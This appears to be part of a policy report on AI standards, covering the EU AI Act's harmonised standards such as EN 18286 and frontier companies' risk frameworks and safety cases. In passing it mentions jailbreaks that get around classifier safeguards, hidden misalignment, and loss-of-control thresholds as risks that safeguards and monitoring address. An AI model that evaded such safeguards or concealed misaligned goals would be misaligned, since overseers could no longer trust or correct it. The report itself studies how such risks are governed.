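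A compliance officer can use the catalogue to find standards by industry or application. It also makes duplication easier to see, though someone still has to remove it. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the catalogue links to pages where users can download or buy the documents, but does not contain them. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, which helps fund their work, so a small company may find that five documents apply to it and have to pay for each before it can compare them.

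Joint work on a specific problem looks more promising. IEC, ISO, ITU and other bodies are collaborating on standards for detecting deepfakes and tracing where images and recordings come from. MLCommons also has a formal liaison with SC 42, which gives the people who write benchmarks a way to contribute to the committee that writes more general standards.

Others have proposed a larger role for AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* considers three possible collaborations. Ten like-minded countries and the EU could move quickly and might agree on safety thresholds, but other countries would have little reason to accept the result. The United States and China, perhaps with some of those countries, could start with plans for responding to incidents. SC 42's full membership would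 give a standard the most legitimacy but would be the slowest. These assessments are the paper's own judgements, and it recommends using all three collaborations for different subjects. The institutes had done little standards work when the paper appeared in 2024, and Roberts and Ziosi later found that their links with the traditional standards bodies were still weak.

### One body or several?

Supporters of a single body can point to much wasted effort. ITU's members have a standard for benchmarking foundation models, MLCommons has its own safety benchmark, and government institutes write more tests. A developer may have to run several of these to satisfy different customers, and the results may not be comparable.

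Having several standards bodies also allows forum shopping, in which a company or government takes its proposal to whichever body is most likely to accept it. For example, a company might lose an argument in an ISO committee over whether outsiders should test its models. It could then help write a consortium guideline that lets developers do the testing, and tell customers it follows recognised practice. Roberts and Ziosi warn of this risk, though they do not measure how often it happens.

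Important work can also go undone because no body takes it on, such as choosing the test method and pass mark when a standard only requires an evaluation. Anja Kaspersen of IEEE said of AI governance that "the fragments exist, but the middleware doesn't", using "middleware" to mean the parts that would let systems from different countries work together.

A single body would not automatically solve these problems, because duplication also arises within one organisation. IEEE has more than a dozen projects in its 7000 series on AI ethics alone, and Schiff finds that some of them compete to cover the same topics. Several of the standards also refer users to others, which refer to still more, so a company that tries to comply fully can face a very long list of standards.

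The history of the internet is a good argument for letting standards bodies compete. ISO tried to write the basic standards for connecting computers, but most users adopted those of a newer organisation, the Internet Engineering Task Force. If ISO alone had been able to decide, the less successful design might have won. Early AI standards on bias were mostly designed for classifiers, which sort people or things into groups, and their methods do not transfer easily to a model that writes text. If a single authority had made those methods compulsory, it might have held back better ones until the next revision. But the internet also created strong pressure to agree, because computers with incompatible standards could not communicate, and AI safety lacks that pressure.

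People also disagree about whether one body or several would be easier for companies to capture. A company that gained control of a single body would control all the standards, whereas with several bodies its opponents could object elsewhere. But following several bodies takes time. A civil society expert with five hours a week could give each of the nine bodies in the table about half an hour, while a large company can send someone to every meeting. Dividing the work may therefore increase the influence of large companies, unless somebody pays for other people to take part.

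The case for common tests looks stronger than the case for a single authority. In boiler safety, several organisations already use one code. Roberts and Ziosi's proposed division of labour could do something similar for AI if an ISO standard named a specific version of a test protocol and the group behind the protocol kept it up to date. But the people who write the test would decide much of what the standard means in practice. If they work for the companies whose models are being tested, outsiders need a way to object before ISO adopts the test and each time it changes.

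## A test case in law: the European attempt to write AI standards to order

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write common standards explaining how to meet these duties. This request tests the idea that AI lacks standards because nobody with authority has demanded them. The first standard came more than a year late, and it is a process standard on quality management.

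### From a legal duty to a legal presumption

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. By contrast, the American rule for pressure vessels on ships states the factor of 1.30 in the regulation itself. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it gives no figures, so any figures have to come from elsewhere.

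The European Commission described most of the route from law to standard in a reply of February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. For the duty to manage quality, the only one that has completed the route, the steps were these:

1. Requirement: Article 17 of the Act obliges the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to run a quality management system.
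2. Request: the Commission formally asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard. It made its first AI request, M/593, in May 2023 and replaced it in 2025 with M/613, to match the final Act.
3. Drafting: experts in the joint committee JTC 21 write the text. Seven Commission officials follow the committee and explain the law, but they neither draft nor vote.
4. Mapping: an annex to the standard, normally called Annex ZA, shows which clause covers which part of the law.
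5. Enquiry and vote: the national standards bodies collect public comments on the draft and later hold a formal vote.
6. Citation: the Commission checks the finished text against the law and its own request. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
7. Presumption of conformity: from then on, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

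The mapping matters because the presumption covers only what the annex lists. In the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, the presumption applies only to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". A provider can ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way, although this is usually more work and less certain. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

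A harmonised standard can also affect who checks a product. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards choose a procedure without an outside inspector, even when the product contains high-risk AI. The quality of the standard is especially important for these products, because they may go on sale without an independent check.

The request covers high-risk systems only. For general-purpose models, the EU relies for now on a voluntary code of practice.

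### A deadline missed and a law postponed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission issues its first request, M/593 |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds problems |
| 30 April 2025 | The deadline in the first request passes |
| 2025 | The Commission issues the amended request, M/613 |
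| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force and postpones the high-risk duties |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes legal effect after the Commission cites it |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI under the product laws in Annex I |

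The review of February 2025 involved about a dozen officials. With two months left before a deadline, they found problems with basic matters: how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one should cover.

The EU then postponed the law's high-risk duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force six days before most of those duties would have begun. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, explains that providers of the systems in Annex III, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027. Providers whose AI falls under existing product laws, such as the law on medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The first group gained 16 months and the second 12. Both dates are fixed, so the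 duties will apply even if the standards are still missing.

The regulation's preamble gives the late standards as one reason for the heavy burden on companies. Another is that member states were slow to set up their authorities and their arrangements for conformity assessment. As a partial remedy, inspection bodies that already work under the product laws may assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months, under certain conditions. Even with finished standards, the original timetable would not have worked, because some of the people who were supposed to apply them were not in place.

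### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 tells a provider how to set up, run and maintain a quality management system. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the standard applies to every sector and gives companies a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. Article 17 of the AI Act requires the quality management system to include, among other things, written procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and to set out who is responsible for what.

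Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It must decide in advance which tests to run before, during and after development, and how often. It must also keep records and be able to report serious incidents to the authorities. An auditor can object if the company skipped a planned test or cannot produce the results. But if the tests show that the software wrongly rejects five qualified applicants in a hundred, the auditor needs a limit from another source to judge whether five is too many.

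The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards seems to have been written for ordinary products. Requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and allow an objective verdict. The requirements should also concern the product and its design, not the company's competence or resources. As a quality management standard, EN 18286 has to concern the company, which is reasonable because Article 17 itself regulates the provider. But this means the first AI standard to get through was one for which reproducible product tests mattered least.

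Some descriptions of EN 18286's legal effect are too broad. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) says the standard gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act as a whole. When BSI published this on 23 July 2026, the standard gave no presumption at all because the Commission had not yet cited it. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) is more precise. The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the presumption concerns Article 17. Even within that article, the presumption covers only the requirements that the standard's annex maps to its clauses.

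The confusion is understandable, because the standard touches on many subjects. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, and EN 18286 requires a company to have procedures for these. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set out what the AI system itself has to achieve, and a provider that follows EN 18286 still has to show separately that its system meets them.

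ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, was already a candidate for this job. The Commission examined it and found it unsuitable for Article 17, because the two differ fundamentally in purpose and in what they mean by "risk". ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will reach its objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm, including harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the hiring software unfairly rejects disabled applicants, a company could record this under ISO's meaning as a risk of lawsuits and lost customers, whereas under the Act's meaning the harm to the applicants counts whether or not anyone sues.

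The Commission's objection looks sound, but it added to the fragmentation. There are now two management standards for AI, and certification to the international one gives a company no presumption of conformity in Europe.

### The standards still in preparation

Most of the work that could produce tests of AI systems is unfinished.

| Subject | Article of the Act | What the law requires, in outline |
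|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Find, judge and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
| Data and bias | 10 | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias |
| Logging | 12 | Record events automatically while the system runs |
| Transparency and human oversight | 13 and 14 | Give users proper instructions and let people supervise the system |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Perform at an appropriate level and cope with errors |
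| Cybersecurity | 15 | Resist attempts to manipulate the system |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Follow a set procedure to show that the system complies |

JTC 21 was still drafting all of these in February 2026. None was cited before EN 18286, which was cited in October. CEN-CENELEC's article on that standard describes risk management, cybersecurity and logging as subjects for the wider set of standards to come.

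EN 18286 gives some idea of how long the last stages take. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), dates from October 2025, and the public enquiry began on 30 October, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The standard took legal effect eleven and a half months later. At the same pace, another draft would have to enter its enquiry by mid-December 2026 to be ready on 2 December 2027, when the duties begin, and companies would then have no time to adapt to it.

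Manufacturers of products such as medical devices will have to wait for a further set of standards. The Omnibus regulation calls on the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product laws, so that manufacturers do not have to test and document everything twice. These are supposed to build on the AI standards already cited in the Official Journal, but only EN 18286 was available in October 2026.

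### Could the Commission write the rules itself?

If suitable standards are missing, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity. The European Ombudsman asked in September 2025 whether the Commission would use this power to replace deficient standards. The Commission answered in February 2026 that it had no such plans at that stage. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory.

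Common specifications would remove the need for agreement among national standards bodies and end any advantage a company might gain from holding up a committee. But the officials would still have to find a sound way to measure robustness or bias, with less help from the engineers who build the systems. The Commission says that it values standards partly because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, by KAN, a German organisation that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, refers to a critical position paper on common specifications that KAN published in 2024.

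The Commission is also trying to speed up the standards system as a whole. Orgalim, an association of European technology industries, cites an official evaluation that puts the average time from drafting a request to citation at 6.1 years. KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the Commission finished an impact assessment of possible reforms in May 2026 and that its internal scrutiny board discussed it on 17 June. In October the Commission proposed a reform meant to cut the average from about six years to four.

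The standards bodies object to taking all the blame for the six years. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné* calculates that the Commission takes 1.7 years on average to prepare and adopt a request. The bodies say they cannot start drafting until then, and they put the drafting itself at 3.1 to 4.4 years. They have an interest in this breakdown, but it helps in judging the reform. If the request stage disappeared, 4.4 of the 6.1 years would remain, so the reform has to speed up the later stages as well.

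A four-year average would still have been too slow for the AI Act. The original timetable left two years between the Act's entry into force and the first duties for high-risk systems. For a four-year process to finish in time, the Commission would have had to begin its request two years before the Act entered into force, while legislators were still debating its requirements.

### Who wrote the drafts?

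Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025 that large technology companies dominated the drafting and that the public could not see who was taking part. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September, according to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025).

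The group cited two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice to argue that if the public has a right to see harmonised standards, it should also be able to see how they came about. In 2016, in a case about the building company James Elliott Construction, the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In 2024, in a case brought by the organisation Public.Resource.Org, the court found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards.

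The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect before citation and so is not yet part of EU law. It argued that releasing the working documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

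That is a good reason not to ban people with an interest, but it hardly justifies keeping those interests secret, since a committee could publish its members' employers without excluding anyone. And because the public's right to see the text depends on its legal effect, people gain that right only after the committee has finished its work. Even then, an outsider who finds a weak clause cannot find out who argued for it.

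Some information is already public. Anyone can comment on a draft during the enquiry, and JTC 21 helps issue a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The November 2025 issue, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), announced a four-day plenary in Copenhagen and a forthcoming report on it. The committee keeps its agendas and minutes internal. Under its code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent.

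The evidence on who holds influence is thin. The Commission has no official figures, but cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This counts against the simplest version of the complaint, but "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and a head count does not show who wrote the text. Small Business Standards, an organisation for smaller firms, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. Trade unions and consumer groups also take part with EU funding. The trade union confederation ETUC receives about €366,000 a year for its standards work in all fields, not just AI.

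In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She wanted to know what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness from the standards bodies. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she asked the Commission to act on 27 November. The Ombudsman cannot force it to comply.

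### Why the standards came late

The immature science of testing AI models is a plausible cause of the delay. It is consistent with the first standard being one that needed no new way to measure a model. It is also consistent with the officials' complaint about the level of technical detail, because it is hard to write a detailed test that nobody has developed. But that first standard, EN 18286, still came more than 14 months after the original deadline. It covers quality management systems, which companies have used for decades, so the lack of a robustness test does not explain why it was late.

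The timetable explains more of the delay. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) dates the first request to May 2023, just under two years before the deadline of 30 April 2025. CEN-CENELEC standards take 3.1 to 4.4 years to draft on average. EN 18286, the first standard, took about 3.2 years from the first request to adoption, so it missed the EU's deadline but was near the fast end of the normal range. The averages cover many kinds of product and may not suit AI, but they suggest that EN 18286 was not unusually slow.

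The unfinished drafts were also still within the usual time range in early December 2026, about three and a half years after the first request. The delay up to that point is therefore weak evidence that AI is harder to standardise than other products. The evidence would become stronger if the drafts remained unfinished beyond October 2027, 4.4 years after the first request.

CEN and CENELEC can fairly say that their instructions changed. They received the first request more than a year before the Act entered into force, and the amended one about two years later. When the legal text changes during drafting, experts have to redo some of their work. But JTC 21 had existed since June 2021, so it did not start from nothing in 2023. It seems more accurate to call the final instructions late than the first request.

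Industry influence is the hardest explanation to judge. The postponement gave companies more time to comply, which gives some of them a motive to delay. Others need the presumption of conformity and lose by waiting. A motive is not evidence of obstruction, and the minutes and affiliations that might provide such evidence are not public. Outsiders need those records to confirm or dismiss the complaint, so the Ombudsman's request matters for more than openness.

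A single case cannot separate the effects of these causes, because they were all present at once and there is no second AI Act with an early request or a more open committee to compare it with. It does show that legal authority is not enough to produce standards on time, but that a legislature can get a process standard for AI within a few years, at least where companies already know how to do what the law requires.

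The standard on accuracy and robustness will be a better test of whether law can produce an engineering code for AI. If it contains repeatable test methods and pass marks for particular uses, that would suggest immature science is a smaller obstacle than it now seems. JTC 21 could instead finish the standard on time by letting each provider choose its own tests and limits. The Commission would then have to decide whether this leaves too much room for the arbitrary choices its checklist is meant to exclude.

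## What risk frameworks require, from an analysis of their texts

The European standards on accuracy and robustness are still drafts, so risk frameworks are the closest thing to safety rules for general-purpose models. Most of these frameworks are public, so a reader can check each requirement for who must act, when, and against what limit. This method, called document analysis, can show whether an outsider could prove that a company broke the requirement.

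### Four kinds of framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets its policies and assigns responsibilities. Under "map", it describes the system, the people it affects and the ways it could do harm. Ziosi and colleagues note that this includes stating why the organisation is developing the system. Under "measure", it chooses tests and tracks the results, and under "manage", it decides which risks to deal with first and whether to go ahead with the system. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024, which lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons among 12 risks, but each organisation must still decide how much help with such weapons is too much.

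ISO and IEC have two standards on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on setting the context, then identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements for a management system, so auditors can certify an organisation against it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, both mainly address narrow AI systems and were largely written before general-purpose models became prominent.

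An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside body audited an organisation's AI management system, within the scope named on the certificate, and found that it met the standard. It does not certify that any model passed a safety test. As with EN 18286, an auditor can check that a company ran the tests it planned, but the standard contains no figure that the auditor could use to demand more tests or better results.

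The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. It must write a framework that covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model, and submit it to the EU's AI Office. For each risk, the Code requires the company to define levels of risk, explain which it will accept, and allow a safety margin, but lets the company choose where to set the threshold.

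The Code is more specific about organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment on who must manage the risks. A company has to assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For biological weapons, the owner might be the manager who runs the filters, while an internal auditor provides assurance by checking that manager's work. More than a year after the Code came out, the report found that this measure most needed clarification, so it includes a detailed checklist for it.

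The fourth kind is companies' own frameworks. Twelve AI developers had published one by the time of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI. These frameworks are usually more specific about dangerous capabilities than the public ones, and they are the only kind that sets out what a particular company will do about a particular model.

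### Help with biological weapons, from threat model to release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) starts from threat models, specific ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe. It has two for chemical and biological weapons. In one, people with no more than an undergraduate science degree use the model to make and deploy a known type of weapon. In the other, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs uses it to design a new type whose consequences would be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Such a team normally cannot do this because only a few hundred people in the world have the necessary expertise.

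Each threat model has a capability threshold. An AI model crosses the lower threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic training, and the higher one if it can stand in for scarce specialists. The policy doesn't specify which test result would count as significant help. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

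Stelling and colleagues describe a complete rule as one that pairs an indicator of risk with an indicator of control. When the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must also reach a set value. For example, with invented figures, if novices complete 20 percent more of a laboratory procedure with the model than with a search engine, the safeguards must block 999 out of 1,000 attempts at misuse. Anthropic's policy has the same if-then structure without the numbers, so two careful teams could see novices improve by 10 percent and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

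Above the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to keep a package of safeguards it calls ASL-3 protections. A description from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, sets out four layers for handling misuse:

- Access controls relax the filters for vetted customers, such as safety testers.
- Classifiers, which are smaller AI models, read prompts and answers as they appear and can stop an answer midway.
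- Slower monitoring goes over the answers again in more detail.
- A response team deals with newly discovered jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards.

The current policy requires the classifiers to be at least as robust as the first version that Anthropic used. An outsider with access to both versions could test whether the classifiers meet this minimum, but that test would not show whether the first version was good enough.

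For the higher threshold, Anthropic plans to extend these protections to more kinds of use and to advise governments on early detection. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry but does not commit to meeting it unilaterally. Under that standard, developers should be able to argue strongly that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal the model. This would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

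The decision to release a model rests on an argument about risk. Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the report. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report, but no one outside Anthropic's governance has to agree.

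### Why the companies' levels do not match

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie safeguards to capabilities, but they divide the capabilities differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. According to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026), the level determines which controls OpenAI needs before it develops a model further or deploys it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels (CCLs). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the CCLs and another set of levels, abbreviated TCL, before reaching a conclusion on CBRN risk.

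| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Lower biological threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | High: gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | One CCL: helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm on a severe scale |
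| Higher biological threshold | Replaces a world-leading specialist for a well-funded team | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without people | None |
| Point of comparison | For the higher threshold, the best AI models of 2023 | For High, the tools available in 2021 | Reference scenarios |

Readers can easily misread the terms in these frameworks. OpenAI uses "critical" for its top level, while Google DeepMind uses it in the name of every Critical Capability Level (CCL). Anthropic's "ASL-3" now refers to a set of safeguards rather than a capability.

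The definitions don't match either. A model that could fill in for the missing specialist on a well-funded team would cross Anthropic's higher threshold, but it would reach OpenAI's Critical level only if the people on the team count as experts or the model does all the work itself. A model that helped one of the few hundred specialists design something new might reach OpenAI's Critical level but fall short of Anthropic's threshold, because it wouldn't replace anybody. Anyone converting between the two scales would have to decide who counts as an expert, which neither text specifies.

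Some risks have a threshold in one company's framework but not in another's, so there is no equivalent level to convert to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Anthropic's table of thresholds has rows for weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks.

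Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the most quantitative of its thresholds, but it still left room for dispute. One way to meet it is for AI to progress at twice its normal rate, with automated research as a plausible main cause. If models normally improve ninefold in a year on some measure of effective scale, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Applying the threshold requires estimating the normal rate and separating the effect of automation from the effects of more staff and computing power.

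The research organisation METR had access to Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. A day before the filing, Anthropic had published a document stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a model and the other a company. The difference may have practical consequences, because the policy makes a full outside review compulsory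 only when a heavily redacted report covers a *model* over the threshold.

Applying Google's levels requires similar judgement. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on the 217-page safety report, Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds.

### What the scoring studies found

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve company frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four areas, drawn from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

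They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice of any competitor on each criterion. If one company scored 50 and 0 on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 0 and 50, both would average 25, but their peer ceiling would be 50. The ceiling for the twelve frameworks was 54 percent.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
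|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The differences between the areas seem more informative than the overall scores. In governance, some company has already written down most of what the criteria ask for, and the others could copy it. Yet seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, which hazardous industries have done for decades. In risk analysis, even the imaginary best company reaches only 39 percent. No framework scored 25 percent or more on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, because they usually used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that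 do not exist yet. This fits the earlier evidence that some gaps come from immature science and others from poor implementation.

The percentages should be read with some caution. SaferAI helped design the criteria, since Siméon Campos is an author of both the study and the proposal from which it took them. The scoring involved judgement, and it recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could raise its score by adding paragraphs. Anthropic's 34 percent is also for a version of its policy that the company replaced two months after the study appeared.

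Other evaluations use different criteria. The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, has 33 indicators in six domains and covers much more than the frameworks. In 2024, Alaga and colleagues proposed seven criteria, graded from A to F, but did not apply them. Totals from different schemes can't be compared, which is the same problem as with the companies' levels, on a smaller scale.

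### A pledge that its author could withdraw

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had crossed a capability threshold only after putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place and reassessing the model. The policy committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did, and to pause if it could not.

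Version 3.0 of what Anthropic (2026) calls a "voluntary framework" dropped that pledge in February 2026. The policy's stated reason is that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It now promises to delay development only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

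The argument about competitors is reasonable, but every developer can use it at once. Each of five companies could correctly say that its next model adds little to the danger from the other four, while the total danger keeps rising. Before version 3.0, Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively.

Anthropic could make the change without the consent of anyone outside the company. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. By contrast, the ASME committee printed proposed changes to the boiler code for comment, and a manufacturer couldn't remove a pressure test on its own.

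Not every amendment has loosened the policy. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and the 29 April version gave the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. The May version redefined the threshold for new biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern", in the company's words. Readers can't judge whether this made the rule stricter or looser without knowing which models were close to the old threshold.

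Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI, too, was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as Astra neared the Critical level. When a model approaches a threshold, the developer has the most to learn from the evidence about how to revise it, but also the most to gain from a lenient rule.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a risk framework and sets fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, though Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what would count as a violation. The fines give developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate compliance framework. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, calls that document weaker and objects that it contains no binding commitments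 on how the company uses its models internally.

### Safety cases, the closest bridge to engineering

Some developers now supplement their thresholds with safety cases, the structured arguments that UL 4600 requires for self-driving vehicles. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among its new processes, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their frameworks.

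For biological weapons, the main claim might be that releasing the model will not make a catastrophic attack significantly more likely. A developer can support this claim with an inability argument, which says that the model lacks the information needed to help an attacker, or with a control argument, which says that safeguards will stop people from getting that help. Test results are evidence for one argument or the other. Writing the arguments out shows where the claim is weak. If the model turns out to have the information, the inability argument fails and the claim depends entirely on the safeguards.

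Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to this form. Its section on misaligned AI makes eight numbered claims, some with several sub-claims, and includes a list of limitations and a review by the company's own model, Claude. A critic can dispute one claim and see what else depends on it. But the claims are vague. One is that catastrophic harm from a certain kind of hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which could mean a probability of 55 percent or 80 percent.

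In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for frontier AI omit much of the method that older industries use. Engineers in those industries start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the product retires, whereas the AI versions mostly justify a deployment decision after training. The paper points out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. For a language model, the equivalent would include decisions about what to leave out of the training data. Feakins and colleagues also found a published template that places evidence directly under a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already made.

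Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts the approach for a related reason. He thinks arguing for a conclusion distorts people's judgement, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers do collect evidence about risk throughout development when they write a proper safety case. It is less clear whether commercial developers would write proper ones.

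A designer who claims that a pressure vessel will hold can cite the wall formula, the certified steel and the hydrostatic test, and the assessor does not have to work out again why these matter. Safety cases for frontier AI have few such supporting standards, so the assessor has to judge every test on its own merits. Feakins and colleagues still do not want fixed pass marks. They object to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into standards, because safety cases grew out of regulation that sets goals and leaves the means flexible. A middle course would standardise how laboratories run and report a test, and let developers argue about what the result means.

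### What the record shows beyond the text

The best argument for company frameworks is that they can change as fast as the models do. A committee that had fixed a biological threshold in 2023 might now be enforcing an obsolete test. Frameworks also create records that others can check. In a review of its framework's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, a delay that could be identified only because the framework set a written interval of three months. It also admitted that some tests had omitted basic techniques for eliciting a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

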